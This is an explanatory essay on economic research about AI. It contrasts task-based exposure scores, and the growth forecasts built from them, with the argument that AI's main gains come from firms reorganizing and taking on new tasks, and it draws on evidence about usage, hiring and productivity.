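# Measuring AI's economic impact by the new tasks firms take on, not by the existing tasks of jobs

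## The argument and the terms it uses

One argument about AI's economic impact is that AI, like electricity and computers, will bring most of its economic gains when firms reorganize and take on work they have never done before. Economists who study AI's effect on work usually start instead with a list of the tasks in today's jobs and ask which ones AI could do or speed up. If the argument is right, this method leaves out the largest effect, and economists need to find out when firms will start the new work, which a survey of present jobs cannot show.

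The retailer Walmart illustrates the difference between speeding up an existing task and taking on a new one. A Walmart buyer who asks a chatbot to draft a supplier contract finishes it sooner, so the firm does what it did before at lower cost. But Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and according to Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, about a fifth of them had signed standard terms that often nobody negotiated, because extra buyers would have cost more than they could save. The company then had a chatbot from the software firm Pactum negotiate with these small suppliers. In a pilot with 100 of them, the trade site ProcureCon Supply Chain reports, the chatbot reached agreement with 64 percent, took 11 days on average, and saved 1.5 percent of the spending it negotiated. Pactum, which sells the chatbot, later put the average saving at 3 percent in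 talks with 2,000 suppliers at once, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*.

These savings are small and bargaining is not new, but a study based on the buyers' existing work would count only the hours AI could save on contracts they already negotiate and leave out the contracts that nobody negotiated. The new work also changed who decides. *Negotiating with a robot*, from the Dutch research institute CWI, describes how Walmart sets its budgets and needs in advance and the software closes deals on that basis. A human buyer can make such choices during the talks.

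### Tasks, jobs and exposure scores

A task is a unit of work that produces an output, such as drafting a contract. A job is a set of tasks that an employer gives to one worker. Most research on AI and jobs takes its tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), the most widely cited study of this kind, uses a version that lists 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. One task listed for computer systems engineers is "Monitor system operation to detect potential problems."

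Researchers use entries like that one to compute exposure scores, which estimate how much of a job's present task list AI could do or speed up. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of around 80 percent of US workers, and at least half of the tasks of around 19 percent. The OECD, the International Labour Organization, the IMF and the World Economic Forum all rely on scores of this type, according to *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026). A task counts as exposed if AI could help a worker do it much faster at comparable quality. The paper also notes that exposure does not show whether firms will adopt the tool, whether anyone will lose a job or what will happen to wages.

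### General-purpose technologies and productivity

A general-purpose technology is one that spreads across the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions by the people who use it. The electric dynamo is the standard example. Brookings' *Generative AI at the Crossroads* counts business reorganization among those inventions, along with new goods and more efficient processes. Economists call the users' part of this work co-invention. For example, a factory owner who buys an electric motor still has to work out what to make with it and how to lay out the floor.

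Co-invention already figures in the exposure studies. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that a language model alone could significantly speed up about 15 percent of US work tasks, and that a model together with software built on top of it could do so for 47 to 56 percent. So most of the exposure they found depended on products beyond the model, many of which nobody had yet made. *Generative AI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) classes generative AI as a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan, who helped to introduce that concept in the 1990s, argued more cautiously in *What innovation paths for AI to become a GPT?* (2024) that AI would need some new innovations before it counted as a general-purpose technology across the commercial economy.

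The gains from such technologies show up in productivity statistics. Labour productivity is output per hour of work, and total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all inputs combined. If a warehouse buys ten forklifts and its staff move more pallets an hour, labour productivity rises, but part of the gain comes from the extra equipment. If the manager then rearranges the aisles and the same staff move still more pallets an hour with the same forklifts, TFP rises too. Much of the dispute over AI is about productivity growth because, as Chad Syverson wrote for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), incomes per person cannot keep growing in the long run without it.

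### Four premises and a conclusion

No one economist seems to have set out the whole argument in one place. Put together from several, it runs as follows.

1. Exposure scores take today's tasks as given.
2. Most of the gain from earlier general-purpose technologies came from work that firms had not been doing.
3. Firms could do that work only after they had reorganized, that is, after they had changed who does what, who decides, how work flows or what they sell.
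4. AI is like those technologies in this respect.

Therefore the size and timing of AI's economic impact depend on when firms reorganize and start new tasks.

Hardly anyone disputes that the scores take today's tasks as given. *Harder Than the Task* (2026) points out that O\*NET describes tasks as discrete units, apart from the organization in which people do them. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, add that a fixed list cannot capture how AI may change which tasks exist or create new kinds of work. O\*NET's compilers have dropped, added and re-rated tasks in twelve quarterly updates since 2023, but they can only record work that people already do. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that they measured what was feasible at the time, and that this "necessarily will miss the evolving impact potential" of the models. But this shows only that the scores are incomplete,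 and the tasks they leave out may be trivial.

Leaving out new tasks is a serious omission because, according to the argument's historical claim, they account for the larger part of the gains. The sources usually cited for this claim support it less than they appear to. In *Beyond Computation*, Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded from case studies and statistical work on firms that what a company gets out of computers depends heavily on its investments in organization. In *The promise and peril of generative AI* (2023), the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle wrote that process innovations had driven growth by changing how companies produced as well as what they produced. Both are evidence that reorganization matters, but neither shows that the reorganized firms earned most of their gain from work they had never done. A company can move its machines or drop a layer of approvals and produce much more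 with exactly the same tasks. The step from reorganization to new tasks is probably the weakest in the argument, since someone could accept that the gains depend on reorganization and still doubt that they come mainly from new tasks.

The delay occurs because firms have to reorganize before they can take on new work. If they could start new tasks as soon as they bought a technology, its effects would arrive with adoption, and economists could track sales. Carol Corrado, an economist at the Conference Board, gave an example of the wait on a panel in the Technology Policy Institute's *The Economic Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Factory software at Siemens at first only alerted a worker that a dial might need turning. The company compared the software's predictions with what people did, and let the machine turn the dial itself once the predictions were right 99.9 percent of the time.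 Corrado said this took years for one dial, and Bresnahan added that it takes decades for the whole economy. Turning the dial was also an existing task, and the only change was who made the decision.

The comparison between AI and earlier technologies is the premise that events could overturn soonest. Many of the investments that a company needs before it can use AI, in data, computing power and cloud services, are already in place, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025), and for many users generative AI is just another app. That could shorten the wait considerably, although it concerns equipment more than who makes decisions. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), three researchers at Google DeepMind, raise a more radical objection in *Organizing Intelligence*. Earlier machines had to work inside human firms, they write, whereas AI agents can coordinate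 directly with one another and form their own organizations. New firms could then displace old ones without any established company having to reorganize. The researchers present this as a scenario in a model, not a forecast, and say that agents still coordinate poorly, even where developers run thousands of them in parallel. But if they are right about the possibility, the timing would depend on when agents can work together at scale, and the slow pace at which managers reorganized factories and offices in the past would be a poor guide to it.

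### The strong version and the moderate version

People who accept much of this argument draw one of two conclusions about exposure studies. The strong version is that the studies address the wrong question. The moderate version is that they address a short-run question, about pressure on jobs as employers now design them, and should be supplemented by studies of when firms will reorganize and what new work they will take on.

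If AI could speed up half the tasks in an occupation, a moderate would use that figure to see where workers may need help over the next few years, but would use other measures to estimate the effect on growth. Someone who holds the strong version would think the figure describes a way of organizing work that will not last if the technology succeeds, so a more precise figure would be no more useful.

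Bresnahan leans toward the strong version, having argued in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021) that the large commercial uses of AI involved no substitution of machine for human work at the level of the task. Among newer work, *Organizing Intelligence* comes closest. Imas and colleagues treat the organization as the unit that matters economically, and show with a toy economy how tests of individuals can mislead. A coder in it scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and a writer the reverse. The competence of a firm is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills, a form of average that one weak skill drags down:

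$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar{y}_1 + 1/\bar{y}_2}$$

where $\bar{y}_1$ and $\bar{y}_2$ are the firm's average scores in coding and in writing. For a firm of coders alone this gives 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. A firm with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both skills, so its competence is 5. In firms of six, output per worker rises from 5.0 to 13.8, and nobody has become better at anything. The model also has coordinators, who score 1 at both skills and would come last in any individual test. Alone, a coordinator would earn 0.70. Inside a firm a coordinator earns 2.41, because coordinators let a larger team work well together. Nobody in the example takes up a new task, however. It supports the half of the argument that concerns reorganization.

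Most recent writing on exposure is moderate. *Position* (2026), a paper addressed to machine-learning researchers, keeps the scores as building blocks and proposes combining them with models of how AI spreads and how organizations redesign themselves. Lund and colleagues regard the scores as signals that researchers should keep updating, and object mainly to policy analysts who use the 2023 figures as forecasts. Eloundou and colleagues cited the literature on redesigning whole systems and said they wanted to merge it with the task approach, so the strong version describes their aims poorly. They also declined to predict when firms would adopt the technology, which is half of what proponents of the rival argument want to know.

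Moderates reply to the strong version on practical grounds. Researchers can test whether AI speeds up an existing task, but they cannot run that test on a task nobody has thought of. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, a 2026 review, accepts that such studies "naturally focus on occupations that exist today", and warns of "streetlamp bias", the habit of studying whatever there is data on. Both points seem right. The scores measure something real, and they are popular partly because the data for them exist.

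*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, gives a common description of these studies as an upper bound on the share of tasks AI could automate. This is fair for the tasks on the list, at a given level of AI capability. It is not an upper bound on AI's effect on output, because the list leaves out new tasks, such as negotiating contracts that Walmart never used to negotiate.

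Some critics of exposure scores take neither side. The economist Luis Garicano, in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, argues that firms buy bundles of tasks, so a job is in danger only where AI's part of the bundle is cheap to split off. Online booking split off most of what travel agents did, and their employment is more than 60 percent below its peak in the dot-com years. The remaining agents have moved to planning expensive trips, and their wages have risen relative to the private-sector average. Garicano is concerned with which existing jobs will survive, so a reader could accept his whole argument and still reject the claim that new tasks bring most of the gain.

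Coyle's February 2026 essay *AI Will Transform Business, Not Just Jobs* is the best current statement of the view that reorganization deserves more attention. Coyle writes that public debate has focused on job losses and neglected how AI will change companies. Most firms have not adopted AI, and as more do, she expects "significant corporate reorganization", because AI is an information technology and so affects how firms make decisions. She cites as precedents the digital technologies of the 1990s and after, which let companies replace vertically integrated production with global supply chains, remove layers of management and build platform businesses.

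Coyle leaves open whether AI will flatten firms further and let them contract out more of their work, or centralize them if it can capture tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have and nobody writes down. Her example of such knowledge is a maintenance engineer on the London Underground who knew that trains on the Victoria line needed extra grease on their wheels because the track was unusually curved. When the engineer retired, the trains began to break down more often.

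The essay supports the third and fourth premises, on reorganization and on the likeness to earlier technology, and touches on the second only briefly, in its remarks on platforms. It is about firms, decisions and tacit knowledge. Coyle does not mention exposure scores or O\*NET, or say that economists who use them ask the wrong question. The title's "not just jobs" fits the moderate version better than the strong one. So does her earlier column on statistics, *Measuring AI's economic impact* (Coyle, 2025), in which she asks for data on organizational design, shifting workflows and the use of AI agents, alongside figures on the labour market. She wrote that few such measures exist and that many statistical agencies, above all in the United States, are in disarray.

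## Exposure scores: how they are built and what they have predicted

The lack of data that Coyle complains about is also the best reason for having exposure scores. Cohere (2026), which develops language models, points out that employment and wage statistics take years to show the effects of a new technology, so in the meantime researchers estimate which jobs AI could plausibly affect. The best-known estimates are now old enough to check against what workers and firms have done since.

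### The 2023 rubric, step by step

Eloundou and colleagues began with O\*NET's list of tasks and its 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are broader entries that several occupations can share. For each task or activity, a rater judged whether access to OpenAI's best language model would cut the time a worker of average skill needed by at least half, without making the result worse. A result counted as equally good if the person receiving it would not notice or care that a model had helped. The researchers called the threshold of one half somewhat arbitrary, but they set it high because they expected real savings to fall short of the estimates.

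The rater then chose one of four labels:

- E0: the model does not halve the time, or it lowers the quality.
- E1: the model alone, through something like ChatGPT, halves the time.
- E2: the model alone does not, but it is easy to imagine software built on top of it that would.
- E3: the time saving depends on a system that can also handle images. Eloundou and colleagues merged this label with E2 in all their analyses.

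Raters had to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year, so summarizing a longer document counted as E2. The activity "Negotiate purchases or contracts" was also E2. According to the guidance to raters, each party could write down its point of view and a model could resolve the disputes, though many people would have to agree to use the new tools. The scores therefore count the bargaining that Walmart's buyers already did as work that software could shorten.

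People and GPT-4 both assigned labels. The people were the researchers and contractors who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, so they knew language models well, but they came from a narrow range of occupations. Their labels matched GPT-4's about 66 percent of the time. The main results use the human labels.

To get from tasks to a job, Eloundou and colleagues computed three scores:

$$\alpha = E_1 \qquad \beta = E_1 + 0.5\,E_2 \qquad \zeta = E_1 + E_2$$

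Here $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the shares of the job's tasks with each label, with tasks classified as "core" in O\*NET counting twice as much as "supplemental" ones. The score α covers the model alone, ζ adds full credit for software that someone could build, and β, used for the headline figures, adds half credit.

Take an invented job, a museum's events officer, with six tasks:

| Task | Type | Weight | Label | Weight × value under β |
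|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write programmes and confirmation letters | Core | 2 | E1 | 2 |
| Answer clients from the booking records | Core | 2 | E2 | 1 |
| Negotiate prices with caterers | Core | 2 | E2 | 1 |
| Set up rooms | Core | 2 | E0 | 0 |
| Translate leaflets | Supplemental | 1 | E1 | 1 |
| Greet guests | Supplemental | 1 | E0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 10 and the last column to 5, so β is 0.5. By the same method, α is 0.3 and ζ is 0.7. The officer therefore belongs to the group with at least half of their tasks exposed, although a chatbot alone could halve the time for only two of the six tasks. If the raters had labelled the negotiating task E0, reasoning that caterers prefer to talk to a person, β would be 0.4 and the officer would drop out of the group.

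The result for the whole economy varies in the same way. The share of US workers with at least half of their tasks exposed is 3 percent by α, 19 percent by β (the familiar figure), and 49 percent by ζ. These figures differ only in how much credit a task gets for the added software, since all three use the same raters' labels.

Eloundou and colleagues cautioned that exposure measures potential impact and does not separate AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one. Their assessment leaves out total factor productivity and what AI might do as a form of capital. They found that human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating tasks such as meetings and negotiations, where a model could help in theory but several people would have to change their habits first. They also noted that people have to finish some tasks before starting others, which researchers have since modeled as task chains.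 They conceded that if a list of tasks misrepresents how people do their jobs, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

Other researchers have reused the scores widely. Economists were still using them in employment studies in 2026, according to *Who Counts as Exposed?*, and Daron Acemoglu drew on them to estimate AI's effect on growth.

### How much the scores depend on who rates

Exposure scores can vary widely with the model that assigns them. Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, gave the 2023 rubric and the same tasks to three newer models and compared the results with GPT-4's. Average occupational exposure differed by a factor of 3.6 across the models, and pairs of raters agreed on as few as 57 percent of labels. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an account of the study from Yin's university, gives the range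 as 14 to 51 percent of the average job's tasks. One model put 3 percent of occupations at high risk, and another put 51 percent in that group. Claude 4.5 rated accountants highly exposed, while Gemini 2.5 ranked them much lower.

The estimated economic effects also depended on which model rated exposure. Yin and colleagues used the scores to estimate effects at the level of US counties, and found a statistically significant negative effect with one model's ratings and an insignificant positive effect with another's.

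Part of the instability comes from the E2 label, which covers tasks that would need software or integration nobody has built. *Who Counts as Exposed?*, a paper from MIT, had seven open-weight models (models anyone can download) rate 18,796 pairs of tasks and occupations under an updated rubric. Most of the gap between its labels and the 2023 ones concerned E2 tasks. The paper's index, calibrated to the observed use of Anthropic's Claude, counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores when E2 tasks got half credit, as they do in β, and more when they got none. The paper concludes that no data can settle which weight is right, because the choice is a judgement about how much unrealized potential should count today.

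This problem mostly affects the level of exposure, and the ranking of jobs holds up better. In a British study, Henseke, Davies and colleagues (*Nine Raters, One Index*, 2025) had nine models rate the same work activities for 25 groups of occupations. The share of British jobs with a score above 0.5 was anywhere from under 0.1 percent to 38 percent depending on the model, an even wider range than Yin's. But the correlation between any two models' rankings was between 0.74 and 0.92, and a single model ranked the jobs almost identically when run again.

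Yin, by contrast, told Northwestern that the rankings of the models in her study "barely correlate with each other." Differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement. Henseke and colleagues asked each model to spread its probability over the four labels, whereas the 2023 rubric allows only one, and they set the threshold for exposure at a time saving of 25 percent. They also rated broad activities such as problem-solving, and weighted them by how important British workers said each one was to their job. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), which measures whether AI could learn a task by trial and reward, also found its rubric fairly steady. Each of its three rating models scored between 42.8 and 43.9 percent of tasks as zero, and the index's broad relationship with other exposure measures held whichever model did the rating. Careful design can therefore remove much of the noise,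 but not an error that all the raters share.

In IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), Yin recommends that economists keep using the scores but publish the range of estimates from several methods, and that governments stop basing training programmes on a single model's ratings. Her advice seems right, because the scores give good reason to believe that programmers are more exposed than roofers, but little reason to believe that the share of highly exposed workers is within ten points of 19 percent.

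### Exposure and actual use

The most direct check is to ask workers whether they use AI for the tasks that raters thought it would help with. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) does this with a survey that mirrors the US government's labour force survey. The survey covered about 5,000 adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Workers saw the ten most important O\*NET activities for their occupation and said which they performed, and which of those they regularly used generative AI for. By May 2026, 45 percent of workers were using it for their job.

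The table gives the share of the variation in use that each of the 2023 scores accounts for, across occupations and across tasks.

| Score | Variation across occupations | Variation across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| α (model alone) | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| β (half credit for added software) | 40.2% | 33.8% |
| ζ (full credit for added software) | 49.6% | 43.9% |

For ζ this amounts to a correlation of 0.70 across occupations. That is a strong result given that raters made these judgements more than two years before the survey, when ChatGPT was a few months old, and mostly about software they had to imagine. An older exposure score, which the computer scientist Edward Felten and colleagues built in 2021 from the abilities each occupation requires, does slightly better, at 52.9 percent.

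The contrast between α and ζ also bears on the rival argument. Of the three scores, ζ, which assumes a great deal of further invention, predicts use best, while α, which assumes none, barely predicts it. This does not prove that co-invention by firms led to the use, because some of what raters labelled E2 in 2023, such as summarizing long documents or looking up recent facts, is now an ordinary feature of chatbots. Better models may have supplied much of the invention that ζ assumes, without any effort from the firms that use them.

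Bick and colleagues used ζ to predict that 54 percent of receptionists and information clerks would use generative AI, but only 7.6 percent did. The prediction was also too high for medical secretaries (61 percent against an actual 16.8) and bank tellers (51.8 against 18.1). It was too low for chief executives (52.4 against 79.7) and special education teachers (38.6 against 70.9). The occupations with less use than predicted are mostly clerical, with standard procedures, confidential data and compliance rules. Those with more use than predicted tend to let people decide how they work. Bick and colleagues suggest that some of the neglected tasks may need "costly workplace reorganization" before AI can help with them. This conjecture matches the third premise of the rival argument, though it comes from researchers on the other side.

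These errors also show that the correlation comes from how well the scores separate desk work from manual work, which a much cruder index might do too. The scores are less reliable among desk jobs, where the large misses are clerical jobs that many people would name first as ones AI will automate.

Even in occupations with heavy use, many workers don't use AI. In about six out of ten occupations, weighted by size, fewer than half of workers use generative AI at all, and fewer than 3 percent of tasks have a usage rate above one half. Workers in the same occupation also make different choices about the same task. The task alone accounts for about 11 percent of the variation in whether a worker uses AI for it. Adding who the worker is raises the figure to 44 percent, but age, sex, race and education explain little of the difference. Experience with AI appears to matter. Among current users,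 those who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.4 more tasks than newer users, when the average worker performs 4.7. Exposure scores assign one number to everyone who does a task, so they cannot capture these differences between workers.

Records of chatbot use are consistent with the survey. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) found that 68 percent of observed Claude use was for tasks that the 2023 raters thought a model alone could speed up, and 3 percent was for tasks they thought it could not help with. These figures cover only one company's traffic, and Bick and colleagues found that their survey and three companies' chat records agreed poorly about which tasks people use AI for, with every pairwise correlation below 0.4. Still, the small share of use in the "no exposure" class suggests that the method is at least partly right.

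### Exposure and hiring

How much workers use AI doesn't show how it affects jobs, because a worker who finishes faster may be in more demand or in less. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful attempt to separate the two effects, though it covers the years before generative AI spread. Using résumés and job advertisements from 2010 to 2023, they identified the employees who built each firm's AI applications, extracted from their résumés what the applications did, and measured how closely each one resembled the O\*NET tasks of the firm's other workers. Exposure in their study therefore reflects applications that employers have built, which is firmer evidence than a rater's opinion that AI could do a task.

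In Hampole and colleagues' model, the average exposure of a job's tasks and the concentration of that exposure in a few tasks have opposite effects. Suppose two jobs each have four equal tasks, and AI takes over a quarter of every task in the first job and all of one task in the second. Average exposure is 25 percent in both, but the second worker can spend the freed time on the other three tasks, where people are still needed, and so becomes more valuable there. Hampole and colleagues give a basic customer service chatbot as an example of spread-out exposure and automated expense reports as an example of concentrated exposure.

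Firms that adopt AI differ from firms that do not, so a simple comparison would mislead. The researchers therefore used differences in where firms had historically recruited. If a bank had always hired from a university whose graduates later moved into AI, adopting AI became cheaper for that bank for reasons unrelated to its prospects. The researchers found that an increase of one standard deviation in average exposure cut an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5 percent over five years, while an increase of one standard deviation in concentration raised the share by about 7.5 percent.

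The total effect was small. Well-paid, highly exposed occupations lost about 3.1 percent of employment within firms relative to the least exposed, but this loss disappeared in the economy as a whole because firms that adopted AI grew faster and employed more people in those occupations. Exposure accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in how occupations' employment shares changed. Business, financial and engineering occupations lost nearly 2 percent of their share over five years. Some jobs with little exposure to AI, such as preparing and serving food, also lost share because their employers were less likely to adopt AI and grew more slowly.

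An average score such as β measures a job's overall exposure but not how concentrated that exposure is in particular tasks, so two jobs with β = 0.5 may have opposite prospects. Anyone with the task-level labels could also calculate the concentration, so this is a criticism of how people use the scores, not of the task list.

Some of the best evidence for the period since ChatGPT comes from Denmark, whose statistical office kept asking firms about AI when the EU dropped the question for a year. In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from the Danish central bank, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) identified firms that first reported using AI in 2023 and linked them to a register of every wage payment in the country. They estimated each firm's employment trend in 2021 and 2022, then measured how far its employment later departed from that trend, compared with firms in the same industry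 that reported no AI use.

Employment at adopting firms fell about 6 percent below its own trend after two years, relative to other firms, and about 11 percent by late 2025. The gap was widest in the occupations most exposed to AI, where employment fell roughly 25 percent below trend, against 7 percent in other occupations. The decline came from reduced hiring, while layoffs did not increase and wages did not change. Young, university-educated workers bore more of the decline than others.

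This is the best single piece of evidence that exposure scores identify the right jobs, but it has several limits. All of the decline in total employment came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent workers. Total employment at large adopters stayed on trend, though they shifted staff from exposed occupations to others. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap, since a firm may adopt AI and limit hiring as parts of the same plan. About half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable. The effect was also too small to change Danish employment as a whole.

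The Danish data also show how a study that had only exposure scores could overstate AI's effect on employment. Industries with high exposure lost jobs, but when Bonin and colleagues broke the decline down, AI adoption accounted for only about a quarter of it. The rest occurred because those industries had more firms that were shrinking anyway.

In Britain too, changes that track exposure scores may have causes other than AI. Henseke and colleagues found that the pay gap between more and less exposed occupations had narrowed since 2022, whichever of the nine models supplied the scores, but the narrowing began before ChatGPT. New vacancies also fell in exposed occupations. Once the researchers controlled for how easily people can do each job from home, the fall disappeared, and scores from seven of the nine models showed a rise instead. Jobs that a language model can help with are mostly jobs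 that people can do from a laptop, and employers were already rethinking those after the pandemic.

*AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review of evidence up to September 2025, reported that US companies adopting AI had cut hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 by 13 percent, while effects in Denmark were under 1 percent. The newer Danish study suggests the two countries are more alike, at least among small firms. On current evidence, a high score is a reasonable sign that workers in an occupation will use AI more than others and that adopting firms will hire fewer of them over the next few years. It is a poor basis for forecasting total employment and doesn't show when the effects will occur.

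That is enough for some purposes. An official deciding which occupations to watch, or predicting which graduates may struggle to find a first job, needs a ranking of existing jobs before the harm occurs, and no study of reorganization could have provided one in 2023.

### Work that is not on the list

If the museum's events officer starts sending every visiting school class a tour that a model has written around the class's syllabus, something nobody had time to do before, the officer's β is still 0.5. Better raters and better weights would not help, because the new task is not on the list being rated.

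The studies that test the scores share this limitation, so their results cannot show how much it matters. Bick and colleagues asked workers about ten activities from O\*NET. The museum officer could have reported using generative AI for their job, but not for the school tours. Chat records have the same problem because, although people type in whatever they are doing, the companies that publish the records sort the conversations into O\*NET's categories. More than 15 percent of the ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data went under "Edit written materials or documents", an activity that O\*NET lists for occupations employing only 2.4 percent of workers. Bick and colleagues think this is because the sorting software does not usually know the user's occupation, so it classifies a lawyer's brief and a scientist's report both as editing. Work that is new to the economy would presumably be hidden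 under the same broad headings.

Exposure research also offers little help in predicting new work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that few of the studies they reviewed assess how AI might create jobs, and they knew of no academic work that systematically tries to predict new occupations.

The effects of new tasks may nevertheless appear in the data. Hampole and colleagues found that AI adoption raised firms' revenue, profits and employment, and some of that growth could have come from work the firms had not done before. The large Danish adopters that moved staff out of exposed occupations must have given those staff other work. But résumés and payrolls record how many people a firm employs in each occupation, so a bank that sold more of its existing accounts would look the same in them as one that began offering something new.

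## Growth estimates that start from today's tasks

Economists also turn lists of exposed tasks into growth forecasts. They estimate the share of GDP that comes from tasks AI can do or speed up, estimate how much cheaper those tasks will become, and multiply the two. The calculation is simple enough to check by hand, so it is easy to see where it leaves out new tasks.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known forecast of this kind in 2024 and published it as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025). He estimated that over ten years AI would affect tasks worth 4.6 percent of GDP and make them 14.4 percent cheaper on average:

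$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

TFP would therefore be about 0.66 percent higher after a decade, a gain of less than 0.07 percentage points a year. GDP would rise somewhat more, by 1.1 to 1.6 percent, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, because firms would also invest in more equipment.

The 4.6 percent is the product of two estimates. Acemoglu used scores from Eloundou and colleagues to estimate that tasks worth 19.9 percent of GDP were exposed to AI. He then assumed that using AI would be profitable in 23 percent of them. The 23 percent comes from a study that compared the cost of computer vision systems, which interpret images, with the wages they would save.

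The 14.4 percent is based on two experiments with generative AI. Professionals doing writing tasks gained 40 percent and customer service agents gained 14 percent in their first month, an average of 27 percent. Acemoglu treated this as a saving on labour. Labour accounts for a little over half of the cost of the affected tasks, so the saving on their total cost is 14.4 percent. His April 2024 draft used a slightly higher labour share and gave 0.71 percent, the figure in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), so both numbers are cited.

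Acemoglu could multiply the two percentages because of a theorem the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. If firms already put workers and equipment to their best use, a small improvement in one activity raises the economy's TFP by that activity's share of GDP times the proportional saving. Suppose an economy produces $100 worth of goods and spends $4.60 of that on the affected tasks. When the tasks become 14.4 percent cheaper, firms can produce the same goods with 66 cents less of labour and equipment. Competition has already evened out what the last dollar of inputs earns in each use, so the freed inputs will produce about 66 cents' worth of goods wherever they go, and a forecaster doesn't need to know where that is.

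Acemoglu thought even this forecast might be too high. The experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn, while some later uses will be in tasks where the right decision depends on context and nobody can measure success objectively.

### Where new tasks drop out

A task that nobody does yet has a zero share of GDP, so multiplying that share by any saving gives a gain of zero. Hulten's condition also rules out the gain from a new task. If inputs earn the same in every use, moving them between uses gains nothing, but a new task is worth starting because inputs earn more there than in their old use.

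Suppose that within ten years AI makes it possible to monitor chronically ill people at home around the clock, a service nobody sells today, and that this service grows to 3 percent of GDP. Suppose also that the nurses, engineers and computers behind every $100 of the service would have produced $80 worth of something else. The economy gains $20 on every $100, and 20 percent of 3 percent is 0.6 percent of GDP. This is almost as large as Acemoglu's forecast for the whole decade, and his formula leaves out all of it because no existing task has become cheaper.

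The gain depends heavily on the $80. If the same people and machines would have produced $95 worth elsewhere, the gain would be only 0.15 percent of GDP, although the service would look just as large in the national accounts. Adding new tasks to a forecast like Acemoglu's therefore means estimating what the resources would otherwise have produced, which can't be worked out from the size of the new industry.

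Acemoglu's calculation covers automation and the help AI gives workers with tasks they keep, but he does not dismiss new tasks. When MIT interviewed him, he wondered where new tasks for people would come from and said, "I don't think we know those yet". He also warned that some of them could do harm. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a comparison of growth predictions, notes his concern about AI tasks with "negative social value". His own example is designing algorithms for online manipulation. If the invented service above were manipulative advertising that cost its targets $40 for every $100 of sales, GDP would still rise by 0.6 percent, but people would be worse off by an amount equal to 0.6 percent of GDP. A forecast that included new tasks could therefore show a larger gain in GDP but a smaller gain in welfare.

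### The same formula with other inputs

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used Acemoglu's formula and his draft's labour share but replaced the other three inputs. Their estimate was about ten times as large as his.

| Input | Acemoglu's draft | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks in which AI pays | 23% | 50% |
| Saving on labour | 27% | 40% |
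| Labour's share of cost | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| TFP gain per year | 0.07 points | 0.68 points |

Exposure makes the biggest difference. The 60 percent comes from a study that scored the abilities jobs require instead of their tasks. It gave no share of GDP, so Aghion and Bunel assumed that the exposed share of GDP would be similar. For the saving on labour, they included an experiment in which programmers gained 56 percent. Acemoglu had set it aside because the task was too narrow. They also used the 25 percent that customer service agents gained after a few months. Their best criticism is that Acemoglu's use of the 23 percent implied that AI would get no cheaper in ten years. They assumed that computing costs would fall by 22 percent a year, as they had recently. On that assumption, the computer vision study's estimate of the share of tasks in which AI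 pays is about half.

They got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by using the lowest and then the highest plausible value of each input. According to *AI Economics* (2026), Anthropic put records of how people use its Claude models into the same framework and got 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. The formula turns assumptions about exposure and savings into a growth rate, and economists disagree about those assumptions by more than a factor of ten. But none of the inputs covers tasks that don't exist yet, so the estimates would leave out new tasks even if economists agreed on every input.

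### The historical parallel

Aghion and Bunel also made a forecast without a list of tasks, based on how much labour productivity growth rose during earlier waves of technology. In Europe, it rose from 1.8 percent a year in 1899–1913 to 3.1 percent in 1921–1932, when electricity was spreading through industry. In the United States, it rose from 1.4 percent a year in 1984–1995 to 2.2 percent in 1996–2007, as firms adopted computers and the internet. If AI has a comparable effect, annual productivity growth will be 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points higher over a decade. Aghion and Bunel expected a delay first, because firms have to reorganize work, and an end to the extra growth once the whole economy has adopted AI.

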